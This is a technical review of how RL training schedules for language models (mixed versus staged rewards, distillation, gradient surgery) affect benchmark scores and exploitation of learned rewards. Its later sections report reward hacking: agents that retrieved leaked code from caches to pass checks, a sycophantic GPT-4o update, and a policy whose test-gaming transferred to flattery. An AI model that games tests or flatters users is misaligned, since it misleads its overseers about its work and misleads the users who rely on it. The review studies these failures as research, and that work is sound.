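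Skills learned from separate teachers didn't always combine. One student learned coding from one teacher and long-document work from another, and it improved on benchmarks for each skill. On tasks that required both, it scored 44%, the same as before training. Its teachers scored 50% and 58% on those tasks, and mixed RL reached 46%. On software repair, which combines coding and tool use, distillation did slightly better than mixed RL, at 8.1% against 7.8%. In a toy arithmetic task, mixed RL eventually overtook distillation, probably because a checker can reward a right answer that no teacher would have given.

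The most practical remedy was to include the starting model among the teachers. While the student learned school mathematics from a specialist, the researchers also trained it to match the starting model on coding prompts. Compared with ordinary distillation, its AIME 2025 score rose by 6.7 points, to slightly above the starting model's, and its accuracy on school problems fell by only 0.2 points. Scores improved on five of eight benchmarks outside the specialist's training.

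## Do mixed runs score better than staged runs?

A developer who trains a single policy, without distilling specialists into it, must either mix checkable and judged prompts or train on them in turn. The main argument for mixing is that a model trained in stages forgets what it learned earlier. The Chinese company MiniMax also gives this reason in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). However, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that RL makes a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does, so the loss may be small. Several groups have compared the two schedules by training the same model under each.

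### One optimiser, two kinds of reward

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same PPO settings throughout and no KL penalty. Each stage made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts over 60 iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote one answer to each of 1,024 prompts. The mathematics prompts came from the MATH benchmark's training set, and the chat prompts came from the public UltraFeedback collection.

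In the mixed run, half the prompts were math problems, and a checker scored the answers 0 or 1. The other half were chat prompts, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. The researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's. Each staged run had two full stages, one with each reward. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

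| Training | Iterations | Answers scored by reward model | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Checker alone | 60 | 0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Reward model alone | 60 | 61,440 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mixed | 60 | 30,720 | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Checker first | 120 | 61,440 | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Reward model first | 120 | 61,440 | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

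The staged runs beat the mixed run on both chat benchmarks, and the one that started with the checker also beat it on MATH500. But the staged runs had twice as many updates and twice as many prompts of each kind, so we can't tell from the table which schedule is better. Some of the gaps are also small. When the researchers trained another configuration with two random seeds, its MATH500 scores differed by 2.0 points, almost as much as the 2.2-point gap between the mixed run and the best staged run.

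A smaller run from the same study allows a fairer comparison because the reward model scored 30,720 answers in it, the same number as in the mixed run. This policy trained for 30 iterations on about 3,000 chat prompts. It scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval and 78.6 on MATH500, while the mixed run scored 46.5 and 81.0. Adding mathematics therefore doesn't seem to have hurt the mixed run's chat performance. The staged runs had as much chat training as the policy trained with the reward model alone, but scored 9.0 and 12.4 points lower on AlpacaEval.

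This is some evidence for mixing, but it comes from one benchmark. On Arena-Hard, both staged runs scored slightly higher than the policy trained with the reward model alone. AlpacaEval scores also depended heavily on when training stopped, since the reward-model-only policy rose from 45.1 to 61.2 in the last third of its run.

The subjects covered in a checkable stage may matter more than whether its answers can be checked. When Yin and colleagues followed chat training with questions from many subjects instead of competition mathematics, the policy kept an AlpacaEval score of 60.4. In that stage, a small model compared the policy's answers with reference answers.

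The researchers also had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, grade three of their policies. It gave much lower scores but ranked the policies in the same order. The policy trained with the reward model alone scored 21.9 instead of 61.2 on AlpacaEval and 40.5 instead of 79.4 on Arena-Hard. The policy trained on mathematics with the checker alone scored 8.9 instead of 29.9 on AlpacaEval and 32.8 instead of 64.2 on Arena-Hard.

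Gemini did not grade the mixed or staged runs, but its grades on Arena-Hard roughly halved the gap between two other policies, from 15.2 points to 7.7. If the staged runs' 4-point lead over the mixed run also halved, it would be about 2 points, no larger than Gemini's margin of error.

### Runs with equal budgets

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave mixed and staged runs the same number of training steps in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with a version of GRPO, making two passes through about 8,500 mathematics prompts and 7,500 chat prompts. A checker scored the mathematics answers, and the reward model Yin and colleagues used scored the chat responses.

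The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks and three chat benchmarks. A chat average can be negative because one chat benchmark, WildBench, is scored from −100 to 100.

| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, chat | Llama, mathematics | Llama, chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 | Not given | Not given |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
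| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Mixed, with modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

On Qwen, neither ordinary schedule matched the single-domain experts, falling short by at most 2.4 points in mathematics but by 6.9 to 9.9 points in chat. Cai and colleagues tested several proportions of mathematics to chat and concluded that mixed runs generally score higher on chat and lower on mathematics than staged runs. The equal mixture shown here had the lowest mathematics score of the three schedules, but its chat average was no higher. The direction of the effect on chat depended on the benchmark. The mixture led the staged runs by about 11 points on WildBench and trailed them by 9 and 21 points on AlpacaEval.

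Staging hurt the policy in two ways, the first of which was ordinary forgetting. After four passes through the chat prompts and two through the mathematics prompts, a policy averaged 47.2 on chat. Doubling the mathematics stage lowered that average to 40.3 and didn't improve mathematics performance.

The other problem, which they call rigidity, is that an early stage can limit what the policy learns later. Mathematics training usually lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, while chat training raises it. A policy that starts with mathematics therefore explores less during chat training. This could also explain why the checker-first run in Yin and colleagues' study scored 12.4 points lower on AlpacaEval than the policy trained only on chat.

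The staged runs became less predictable when the researchers added instruction following as a third domain. Training Qwen on chat, then mathematics, then instructions gave scores of 59.9 in mathematics and 31.5 in chat. Training it on mathematics, then chat, then instructions gave 0.9 in mathematics and 20.3 in chat. The mixed run scored 59.3 in mathematics and 49.3 in chat. In the run that scored 0.9 in mathematics, scores on general questions did not fall as well, so the policy may have stopped giving answers in a usable form rather than lost the ability to reason. The researchers don't report the cause.

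In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) found a much smaller difference on Qwen3-4B. They used 8,000 prompts each for mathematics, chat and instruction following. Three language models graded the chat benchmarks, so the results depend less on any one judge. A staged run that ended with mathematics averaged 62.3 in mathematics and 42.1 in chat, while one that ended with chat averaged 60.3 and 44.9. Each of these domains scored higher when it came last, but both runs averaged 48.3 across all benchmarks. The mixed run averaged 47.8, with 60.1 in mathematics and 43.3 in chat.

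Forgetting was also modest in that study. The final mathematics stage removed 1.3 of the 6.6 points that the chat stage had added to the chat average. These Qwen3-4B results are safer to use than the paper's Qwen2.5-7B results, which exactly repeat many of the baseline scores published by Cai and colleagues, some of them under different benchmarks.

*Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports the most closely matched comparison of the two schedules. The developers trained a 3.7-billion-parameter policy on instruction following, two Arabic grammar tasks, mathematics and code. The mixed and staged runs started from the same checkpoint and had 800 updates each, with the amount of training in each domain matched to within 1%. The staged run finished 6 to 11 points below its starting checkpoint on short mathematics problems, although mathematics was its second-to-last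 stage. The mixed run held or improved its scores. This favours mixing, but the developers ran each schedule only once, tested only one order of stages and used only verifiable rewards.

On agent tasks, however, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training on five environments one after another worked about as well as training on them jointly. The staged policies forgot little, though training order affected their scores in environments they had not trained on.

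### Gradient conflict

Both schedules can suffer from gradient conflict, in which a change that improves one skill makes another worse. The gradient of a loss shows how a small change to each weight would alter it, and the optimiser moves the weights the opposite way to reduce the loss. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, which is about training judges on several domains, give a first-order formula for the effect of one mixed update. For mathematics and chat it is

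change in mathematics loss ≈ −η × (w₁ × |g₁|² + w₂ × g₁·g₂)

Here η is the learning rate, g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for mathematics and chat, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights in the update. The dot product g₁·g₂ is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions and negative if they conflict.

Suppose the model has only two weights, with g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Then |g₁|² is 5 and g₁·g₂ is −3. An update on mathematics alone reduces the mathematics loss by 5η. An equal mixture gives

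½ × 5 + ½ × (−3) = 1

so the loss falls by only η. If the chat gradient is twice as long, perhaps because the reward model's scores cover a wider range, the dot product becomes −6. The sum is then −0.5, and the mixed update makes mathematics worse.

Staging doesn't avoid the conflict. With the original gradients, one mathematics step lowers the loss by 5η and one chat step raises it by 3η, for a net reduction of 2η, the same as two mixed steps. If the gradients never changed, the two schedules would give the same result. Any difference between them has to come from something that changes during training, such as the gradients themselves, the policy's entropy or the reference model for the KL penalty.

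Gradient surgery removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. If g₁·g₂ is negative, it replaces the mathematics gradient with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) × g₂

and does the same for chat with the roles reversed. In the case with the longer chat gradient, (−4, 2), the mathematics gradient becomes (0.8, 1.6) and the chat gradient becomes (−1.6, 3.2). An equal mixture of these reduces the mathematics loss by 1.6η, where the ordinary mixture raised it by 0.5η. The reduction in the chat loss falls only from 7η to 6.4η.

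Cai and colleagues apply this correction separately to each module of the network, such as the attention block in one layer. A single correction for the whole model can restrict modules that have no conflict. This modular surgery took about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run and raised Qwen's chat average from 38.0 to 50.6, above the chat-only policy's 47.9. Mixing therefore doesn't have to lower chat quality. But in the three-domain test on Qwen, surgery raised the overall average only from 44.6 to 45.0.

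A developer can apply a similar correction to a staged run. Zhang and colleagues record the main directions in which each stage changed the weights. During later stages, they multiply the part of an update that agrees with those directions by 1.2 and the part that opposes them by 0.2. This raised the overall average of their staged run from 48.3 to 49.5. Modular surgery raised the mixed run from 47.8 to 49.3, so the two schedules still scored almost the same after each was corrected.

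### Forgetting without a visible conflict

A policy can forget even when its gradients show almost no conflict overall. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The model's mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. About three-quarters of the loss came from the question-answering stage, where the questions had known answers, and the rest came from creative writing.

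The researchers also measured the angle between the mathematics and question-answering gradients in a joint run. Over the whole model, the gradients were nearly at right angles, so their dot product was close to zero. One reason is that conflicts in some modules cancelled out agreement in others. Another is that the first-order formula leaves out curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move:

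change in loss = g·δ + ½ × curvature × |δ|²

Here δ is the total change in the weights during a later stage, g is the gradient at the start of that stage, and the curvature is an average along δ. At the end of the mathematics stage, the mathematics gradient may be close to zero, so the second term can be the larger one. If the later stage then moves the weights by 0.2, the mathematics loss rises by 0.02 with a curvature of 1 in that direction, and by 0.10 with a curvature of 5. Ding and colleagues found that the curvature was 4 to 7 times as high along the direction they linked to the damage as along random directions.

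This also suggests that a developer can repair the damage with little extra training, since a small move back along a sensitive direction recovers much of the loss. A short final round of mathematics training raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, with little change in the other domains. This schedule, a staged run with a brief return to the skill that had declined, produced the highest average score of the methods compared in this experiment. Joint training and a final round on all four domains both left mathematics below the single-domain expert.

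### Mixing against separate specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a mixed run with training separate specialists and combining them into one model, as DeepSeek did for V4. It does not test staging. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then applied verifiable rewards in five domains: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks. They trained one policy on all five domains for 1,000 steps. They also trained five specialists for 400 steps each and used on-policy distillation to combine them into a student model.

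The mixed policy averaged 61.2 on nine benchmarks, and the distilled student averaged 61.6. The mixed run needed 58.3% as many GPU hours, about 10,050 compared with 17,230. When the researchers limited the specialists to 200 steps each, for a total of 1,000, and merged them, the result averaged 57.0.

Mixing also improved some individual skills. On AIME 2024, the mixed policy solved 81.2% of problems and the mathematics specialist solved 77.7%. If the mixed batches drew from each dataset in proportion to its size, the mixed policy saw about 32,000 mathematics prompts and the specialist saw 51,200, so practice in other domains probably helped. The benefit varied by problem, and on one AIME 2025 problem the mixed policy succeeded 55% of the time and the specialist 5%, while on another the mixed policy succeeded 58% of the time and the specialist 81%.

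The mixed policy was much worse at checking its own reasoning. When the researchers asked each model whether its written reasoning was enough to support a correct answer, the fine-tuned starting model averaged 83.3% accuracy on four benchmarks, the distilled student 81.0%, and the mixed policy 58.1%. A developer who wants the policy to act as its own judge, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2, could lose self-checking ability that the usual benchmarks don't measure.

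### Sources of disagreement

Differences in training budget explain some of the conflicting results. The staged runs by Yin and colleagues had twice as much training as the mixed run. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the specialists slightly outperformed the mixed run when they had a larger budget, but fell well behind it when the budgets were similar.

The starting model matters too. Under nearly the same recipe, training on chat and then mathematics left Qwen with a chat average of 41.0 and Llama with −0.1. But Cai and colleagues gave Llama easier mathematics problems, so the model may not be the only cause. Size probably explains little, since the direct comparisons of mixing and staging that report a size all used policies with 3.7 to 8 billion parameters. These comparisons therefore don't show whether the results apply to models like DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's, which are many times larger.

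The difference between verifiable and learned rewards does not fully explain the results. *To Mix or To Merge* found little interference among five domains with verifiable rewards, while *Jais 3* reports a clear loss under staging, also with verifiable rewards. The policy in *To Mix or To Merge* may have had less to forget because it had been fine-tuned on 14 million examples. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B trained on a mix of four domains scored lower than separately trained policies, by an amount that depended on the domain.

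It is still unclear why chat training helps mathematics in some experiments and harms it in others. After training on chat alone, Lanchantin and colleagues saw MATH500 fall by 12.4 points, while Yin and colleagues saw it rise by 7.6. Only 4.4% of Yin and colleagues' chat prompts were mathematical, and most of their gain came from fewer reasoning errors rather than better formatting. Lanchantin and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Yin and colleagues also saw a gain, from 43.6 to 47.2, when they started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The two teams used different reward models, chat prompts and training algorithms, and neither tested these differences one at a time.

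Even with similar budgets, neither schedule consistently scores higher. On Qwen, Cai and colleagues found that the better staged order beat ordinary mixing by 1.6 points overall with two domains but lost by 4.3 with three. The differences were small in *CARE-RL* and in the agent experiments, while *Jais 3* favoured mixing. Mixing was more consistent in avoiding the worst results, such as the mathematics score of 0.9 and the chat average of −0.1, which both came from staged runs.

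A developer who stages the rewards therefore has to find a good order, and the evidence conflicts. Cai and colleagues recommend chat before mathematics because that order keeps the policy's entropy higher. Zhang and colleagues got the same overall average with either order, and NVIDIA reversed part of its own order between the two Nemotron-Cascade models. Mixing avoids this search, but the developer has to choose the proportions instead. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, even a model trained on a mixture with 90% mathematics scored lower in mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone.

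## Does mixing raise or lower exploitation of the learned reward?

The comparisons of mixed and staged runs measured benchmark scores, not exploitation. Measuring mixing's effect on exploitation would require giving both schedules equal exposure to the reward and having people or an independent judge grade the answers. No published experiment appears to do this with a learned reward. Yin and colleagues, for example, didn't match exposure or measure exploitation.

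*SimHack* (2026), which is about predicting when exploitation will become detectable, comes closest in design. Two of its training recipes have the same learning rate and 16 rollouts per prompt, but one starts with the prompts on which the initial policy exploits the reward most often and the other leaves them until last. This varies the timing of exploitable prompts but doesn't test whether checked prompts restrain exploitation of a judge, and all the evidence on that question is indirect.

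### Four arguments and their predictions

Suppose again that a staged run and a mixed run each have 20,000 judged prompts. The staged run uses all of them in its last 200 updates, while the mixed run uses 20 per update, out of 100 prompts, for 1,000 updates. Suppose also that the judge gives slightly higher scores to answers that open with praise for the user, and that the policy initially opens 2% of its answers this way.

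Supporters of mixing can point out that the judge drives only a fifth of each update. This dilution slows exploitation but doesn't reduce the total. If an update on judged prompts alone raises the log-odds of praise by 0.02, and a mixed update raises them by 0.004, then

200 × 0.02 = 1,000 × 0.004 = 4

and both policies end up opening with praise about 53% of the time.

Mixing gives the policy more chances to find the judge's flaws only if the mixed run has more judged prompts. Critics object that mixing gives the policy more time to find them, but the number of chances depends on how many answers are judged. If a trick turns up in one of every 10,000 answers and the policy writes four answers per prompt, the judge will score it about eight times in 20,000 prompts, whenever those prompts come.

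Timing matters more if training on checked prompts counteracts the habit of opening with praise through the shared weights. Suppose praise sometimes replaces careful working and leads to wrong answers, so the checked prompts in each mixed update lower the log-odds of opening with praise by 0.002. Those log-odds then rise by a net 2 over the run instead of 4, and the policy ends up opening with praise 13% of the time. Checked prompts can't have this effect in the staged run, because they come before the habit has formed.

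Shared weights can also carry a habit from one type of task to another. A policy that learns to praise people who ask for advice might start praising people who ask math questions. The checker would discourage this if it led to wrong answers, but a correct answer earns full reward with or without praise.

| Argument | Effect of mixing at equal exposure | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
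| Dilution | None | Exploitation depends on the number of judged prompts, whatever else is in the batch |
| More time | None | Exploitation grows as the number of judged prompts grows |
| Anchoring by checked prompts | Lower, for habits that cause wrong answers | Exploits that cause errors fade, while praise and padding survive |
| Spread | Higher, if habits on different prompts reinforce each other | Habits appear on prompts that the judge never scored |

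### How shared weights push an exploit up or down

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied anchoring and spread together in a model small enough for them to compute the probability of every possible answer. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters learned single-digit multiplication from 64 prompts. For each prompt, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers kept this error rate fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer.

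Because the prompts share weights, a reward on one prompt changes the policy's answers to the others. A prompt that accepts a wrong answer makes it more likely everywhere. A prompt that rejects it makes it less likely everywhere, because the zero is below the policy's average reward. In the simplest case, the policy is equally likely to write the wrong answer on every prompt, and all prompts influence each other equally. The combined push is then proportional to

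share of prompts that accept the answer − policy's average reward

If the policy earns a reward half the time, an answer that is rewarded on 25% of prompts has an average advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward) of −0.25, and one rewarded on 75% has +0.25. Once the policy's average reward rises to 0.9, the second answer's advantage falls to −0.15. Training can therefore amplify an exploit early in a run and suppress it later.

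At the start of training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. That share fell to 2.5% when each prompt accepted a different wrong answer, but rose to 16% when all 64 prompts accepted the same one. True accuracy ended at 84% with the shared wrong answer, compared with 97% with different ones. In a control where every prompt had its own parameters, the number of prompts that accepted the same wrong answer made almost no difference.

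The 16% average is uncertain because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%. At three times the learning rate, all ten runs amplified the widely accepted answer. At the two highest rates, training amplified even a wrong answer that only one prompt accepted. Errors that were more widely accepted led to more exploitation at every learning rate where training converged, but whether exploitation rose above its starting level depended on the learning rate.

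These errors were in a checker, but learned rewards often have widespread errors. A reward model that favours long answers is likely to do so on most prompts, so shared weights would tend to amplify padding. Adding checked prompts could reverse this if longer answers were more often wrong. If length made no difference to correctness, the checked prompts would do little to reduce padding.

Developers can use this result to decide which of a judge's errors to repair first. In these experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. Li and colleagues recommend focusing on the errors that the policy already makes across many prompts.

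### Evidence that a sound reward restrains a flawed one

*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) tested a flawed reward in a small experiment. The model had to produce a schedule without overlapping activities, but the reward gave credit only for sorting the activities correctly. When trained on this reward alone, the model learned to give the sorted list as its answer, and its accuracy fell to nearly 0%. Adding two rewards for the schedule itself, with all three weighted equally, restored accuracy to about the level of a model trained without the sorting reward.

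They also trained with the sorting reward alone for the first 10, 20 or 30 of 120 updates, then switched to a reward for the right answer. The longer the first phase lasted, the harder it was for the model to recover. With a first phase of 30 updates, the model did not improve even on its training problems. In the combined run, sorting supplied a third of the reward, which by weight equals 40 updates of sorting alone if that run also lasted 120 updates. In that case, the model tolerated more of the flawed reward when it was mixed with sound ones than when it was used alone at the start.

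This is good evidence for anchoring in a composite reward, where the sound rewards score the same answers as the flawed one. It is weaker evidence for routing, because a checker that scores only arithmetic can't offset a flawed reward on poems. The flawed reward was also computed by a program rather than learned, and the experiment didn't test using it last, the schedule R1's developers favoured for reward models.

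*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes RL training in which the type of prompt determines the reward. Checkers score mathematics, code and explicit instructions, and a language model judges general chat on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers compared training on this mixture with separate runs on chat, instructions and mathematics. The mixed run had a lower training reward in each of these domains, but it scored about as well as or better than the single-domain runs on benchmarks. The developers suggest that mixing may have prevented some exploitation.

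Dilution explains the lower rewards just as well. About 20% of the prompts in the final mixture were chat prompts (21,387 of 104,869). If batches followed these proportions, the mixed policy had as much chat training after 1,000 updates as the chat-only policy had after about 200. To separate the two explanations, the developers would have to compare the policies after the same number of chat prompts, using a judge that was not used in training.

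The clearest case of restraint in *Olmo 3* is a learned reward limiting exploitation of a checker. When the policy trained only on explicit instructions, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. In the mixed run, AlpacaEval stayed high, and the developers credit the judge with keeping the answers well formed. Damani and colleagues likewise used a learned reward to stop a policy from rewriting its tests. Neither result establishes that a checker limits exploitation of a learned reward.

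Including a judge in the mixture doesn't always protect chat quality. General chat made up about 29% of the RL prompts for the Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version's AlpacaEval score still fell from 69.7 to 59.8 during RL, while its AIME 2025 score rose from 23.3 to 57.9. The AlpacaEval drop could reflect exploitation of the judge or the effects of the other tasks.

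### A quirk that spread beyond its own prompts

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's habit of using metaphors about creatures started with a reward for the playful style of its "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI applied this reward only on prompts with the Nerdy instructions. The reward also favoured creature metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI doesn't explain how it computed the reward, but scoring a playful style almost certainly takes a trained model.

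As training continued, creature words became more common on Nerdy prompts and rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts without the Nerdy instructions. The reward never scored the latter, so applying a reward only to one kind of prompt doesn't confine its effects to those prompts.

The absolute effect outside the Nerdy personality was much smaller. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore

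(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as frequent as in other answers. Both findings can be true. If the rate tripled from 4% to 12% on Nerdy prompts, it might also triple from 0.05% to 0.15% elsewhere. A rare habit like this is easy to miss in tests of ordinary prompts.

The quirk could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples. OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. A short, late stage with a flawed reward can therefore affect the next model if developers fine-tune it on the earlier model's answers.

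OpenAI compared prompts with and without the instructions in the same training process, which is fairly good evidence of spread. But it doesn't report a run without the reward or with the reward at a different time, so the same spread might have occurred if the Nerdy training had come last.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found larger effects in the Hacker, a policy designed to exploit rewards. Training it to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. The transfer may be much weaker in an ordinary policy.

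If such transfer happens in ordinary training, a flawed checker could make exploitation of the judge worse in a mixed run. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 study of production RL, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as evidence that reward hacking in production can generalise into broader misalignment. That adds to the concern, but it doesn't establish whether a learned reward should come in early or late.

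### When an added reward weakens the restraint

Adding a reward can also weaken the signal that limits exploitation. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy directly.

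Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the user-feedback reward gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If the feedback reward has weight w, the frank answer's lead is

(1 − w) × 0.2 − w × 0.4 = 0.2 − 0.6w

The flattering answer earns the higher combined reward once w exceeds one third, even if neither reward changes. A mixed run carries the same risk whenever a developer adds another learned reward or gives an existing one more weight.

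The case is weak evidence about mixing. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't say that the primary reward was a checker, or when each reward entered training. The case does show how this kind of problem can get past testing. Offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy.

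### Exploitation and collapse in a mixed agent run

In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of agent task in the same run, including software repair, terminal operations and office work. They later added tasks that involved developing new software features. The office tasks combined programmed checks with a language model's judgments, so the run used both kinds of reward.

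Mixing didn't prevent agents from exploiting the checkers. In one early run on several training environments, including CodeWorld, agents found the code they were supposed to write by looking in build folders, package archives and caches. This happened in 12.33% of all attempts at CodeWorld's feature-development tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. The researchers then removed the leaked code and protected the test files. They don't give a rate for a run on CodeWorld alone, so we can't tell whether mixing made the problem better or worse. But the exploitation does show that checkers can need safeguards too, which weakens the case for relying on checked prompts as an anchor.

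The judge caused a different problem by being too lenient about invalid tool calls in office tasks, which contributed to repeated collapses of the reward there. Training on terminal and software-repair tasks at the same time didn't prevent the collapses. The researchers then strengthened the execution checks, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt with no reward as soon as it contained a malformed call. Training stayed stable for the next 100 steps they report. Because they made these changes together, it's uncertain how much the judge's leniency contributed to the collapses.

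They also ran a test that changed timing while keeping exposure nearly fixed. Starting from the same checkpoint, they compared two schedules with 32 tasks per update. One used a single kind of task in each update and rotated through the four kinds, while the other used eight tasks of each kind in every update. Both schedules therefore used 32 tasks of each kind over any four updates. With rotation, the office reward fell to zero by step 25 and the agents' tool use failed, but the reward remained stable with mixed batches.

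This result favours using each reward in small, regular amounts rather than in short bursts, but the test measured stability, not exploitation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stale rollouts caused the collapse. The model had been updated three times on other tasks between generating those rollouts and learning from them. A staged run that always used fresh rollouts wouldn't have this problem in the same form.

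### Is a late start safer in itself?

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe for language models, puts its learned reward last to shorten the time the model spends optimizing a reward it can exploit. Stage order alone doesn't ensure this, because the last stage can be long. Its final stage draws on 75,815 prompts, so a single pass would involve about 12 times the 6,400 judged prompts estimated for R1. The recipe tracks progress with reward-model scores on held-out prompts. A rise in these scores can confirm that the learned behaviour carries over to new prompts, but it could come from either better answers or exploitation.

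The evidence that exposure to the learned reward matters is stronger. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, the training judge's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the rating from a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. Baldo and colleagues found the same divergence on counselling and stories, and Mahmoud and colleagues found it with a weak rubric judge. DeepSeek saw coding performance fall as a reward model's score rose. These results support limiting judged prompts, but they don't show whether those prompts should be spread out or kept until last.

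*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gives a possible reason to wait before adding the learned reward. It trained a policy on mathematics problems with small language models as judges, and the policy exploited the judges only on hard prompts. An exploit that fooled the judge on a hard prompt received about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy prompts. GRPO's formula can produce a difference this large. An exploit's advantage is +2.65 if it is the only one of eight answers that the judge accepts, and +1 if the judge also accepts three honest answers.

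Training with a checker first could make more of the problems easy and so reduce the incentive to exploit the judge later. But the experiment covered problems with integer answers, which a policy either solves or doesn't. Open-ended prompts, such as requests for counselling, have no such threshold, and a policy whose answers to them are all about equally good may be more prone to exploiting the judge, because GRPO then amplifies small biases in the judge's scores.

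A long stage of training on verifiable rewards might also have the opposite effect, if the policy's answers become as unfamiliar to the reward model as the prompts that made RLHF collapse in Nemotron-Cascade (Wang et al.).

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, tested directly whether earlier training affects later exploitation. They trained Qwen3-14B by DPO at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly the training objective ties the policy to its starting point. They then trained each version by RL against the average score of three small reward models, using school mathematics questions, and measured true performance by the share of correct answers. At each step they calculated

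gap = reward / |starting reward| − accuracy / |starting accuracy|

and added up the gap over the run, counting only steps where it was positive. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative policy, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. They conclude that cautious early training can make later exploitation worse.

The paper attributes this exploitation to low entropy. If that is right, it matters for staging, because Cai and colleagues found that mathematics training usually lowers entropy, so a long stage of verifiable rewards might make a policy more likely to exploit its reward model afterward. But the evidence for this explanation is poor. All three policies had nearly the same entropy after DPO, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative one gained entropy during RL. The proof in the paper's appendix also implies that more conservative training raises entropy,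 the opposite of the claim it is meant to support.

The totals are hard to interpret. Three policies will fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The more conservative policies also had a larger penalty for drifting during RL, so their later training differed too. The gap was negative for most of the run and reached about −3 million for the least conservative policy, probably because the formula divides by the starting reward, which was close to zero. The experiment doesn't show whether early training affects exploitation, and it doesn't compare different times for introducing the reward model.

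### The evidence by direction

The strength ratings below show how well each result answers the question about mixing a checker with a learned reward. Few of these studies set out to test that question.

| Evidence | Direction | Strength | Main confound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, multiplication | Shared weights suppress narrow exploits and favour widespread ones | Moderate for the mechanism | Checker errors in a tiny model; direction depends on learning rate |
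| *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* | Mixing lowers exploitation | Moderate for composites, weak for routing | A program computed the flawed reward; no late-stage run |
| *Olmo 3*, lower training rewards | Mixing lowers exploitation | Weak | Less training in each domain under mixing |
| Zhang and colleagues, mixed batches against rotation | Mixing improves stability | Weak | Stale rollouts; exploitation not measured |
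| Zhang and colleagues, lenient judge | Checked tasks failed to prevent collapse | Weak | Several repairs at once; no unmixed run |
| OpenAI, creature words | Habits spread beyond judged prompts | Moderate for spread, weak for timing | No run without the reward or with another schedule |
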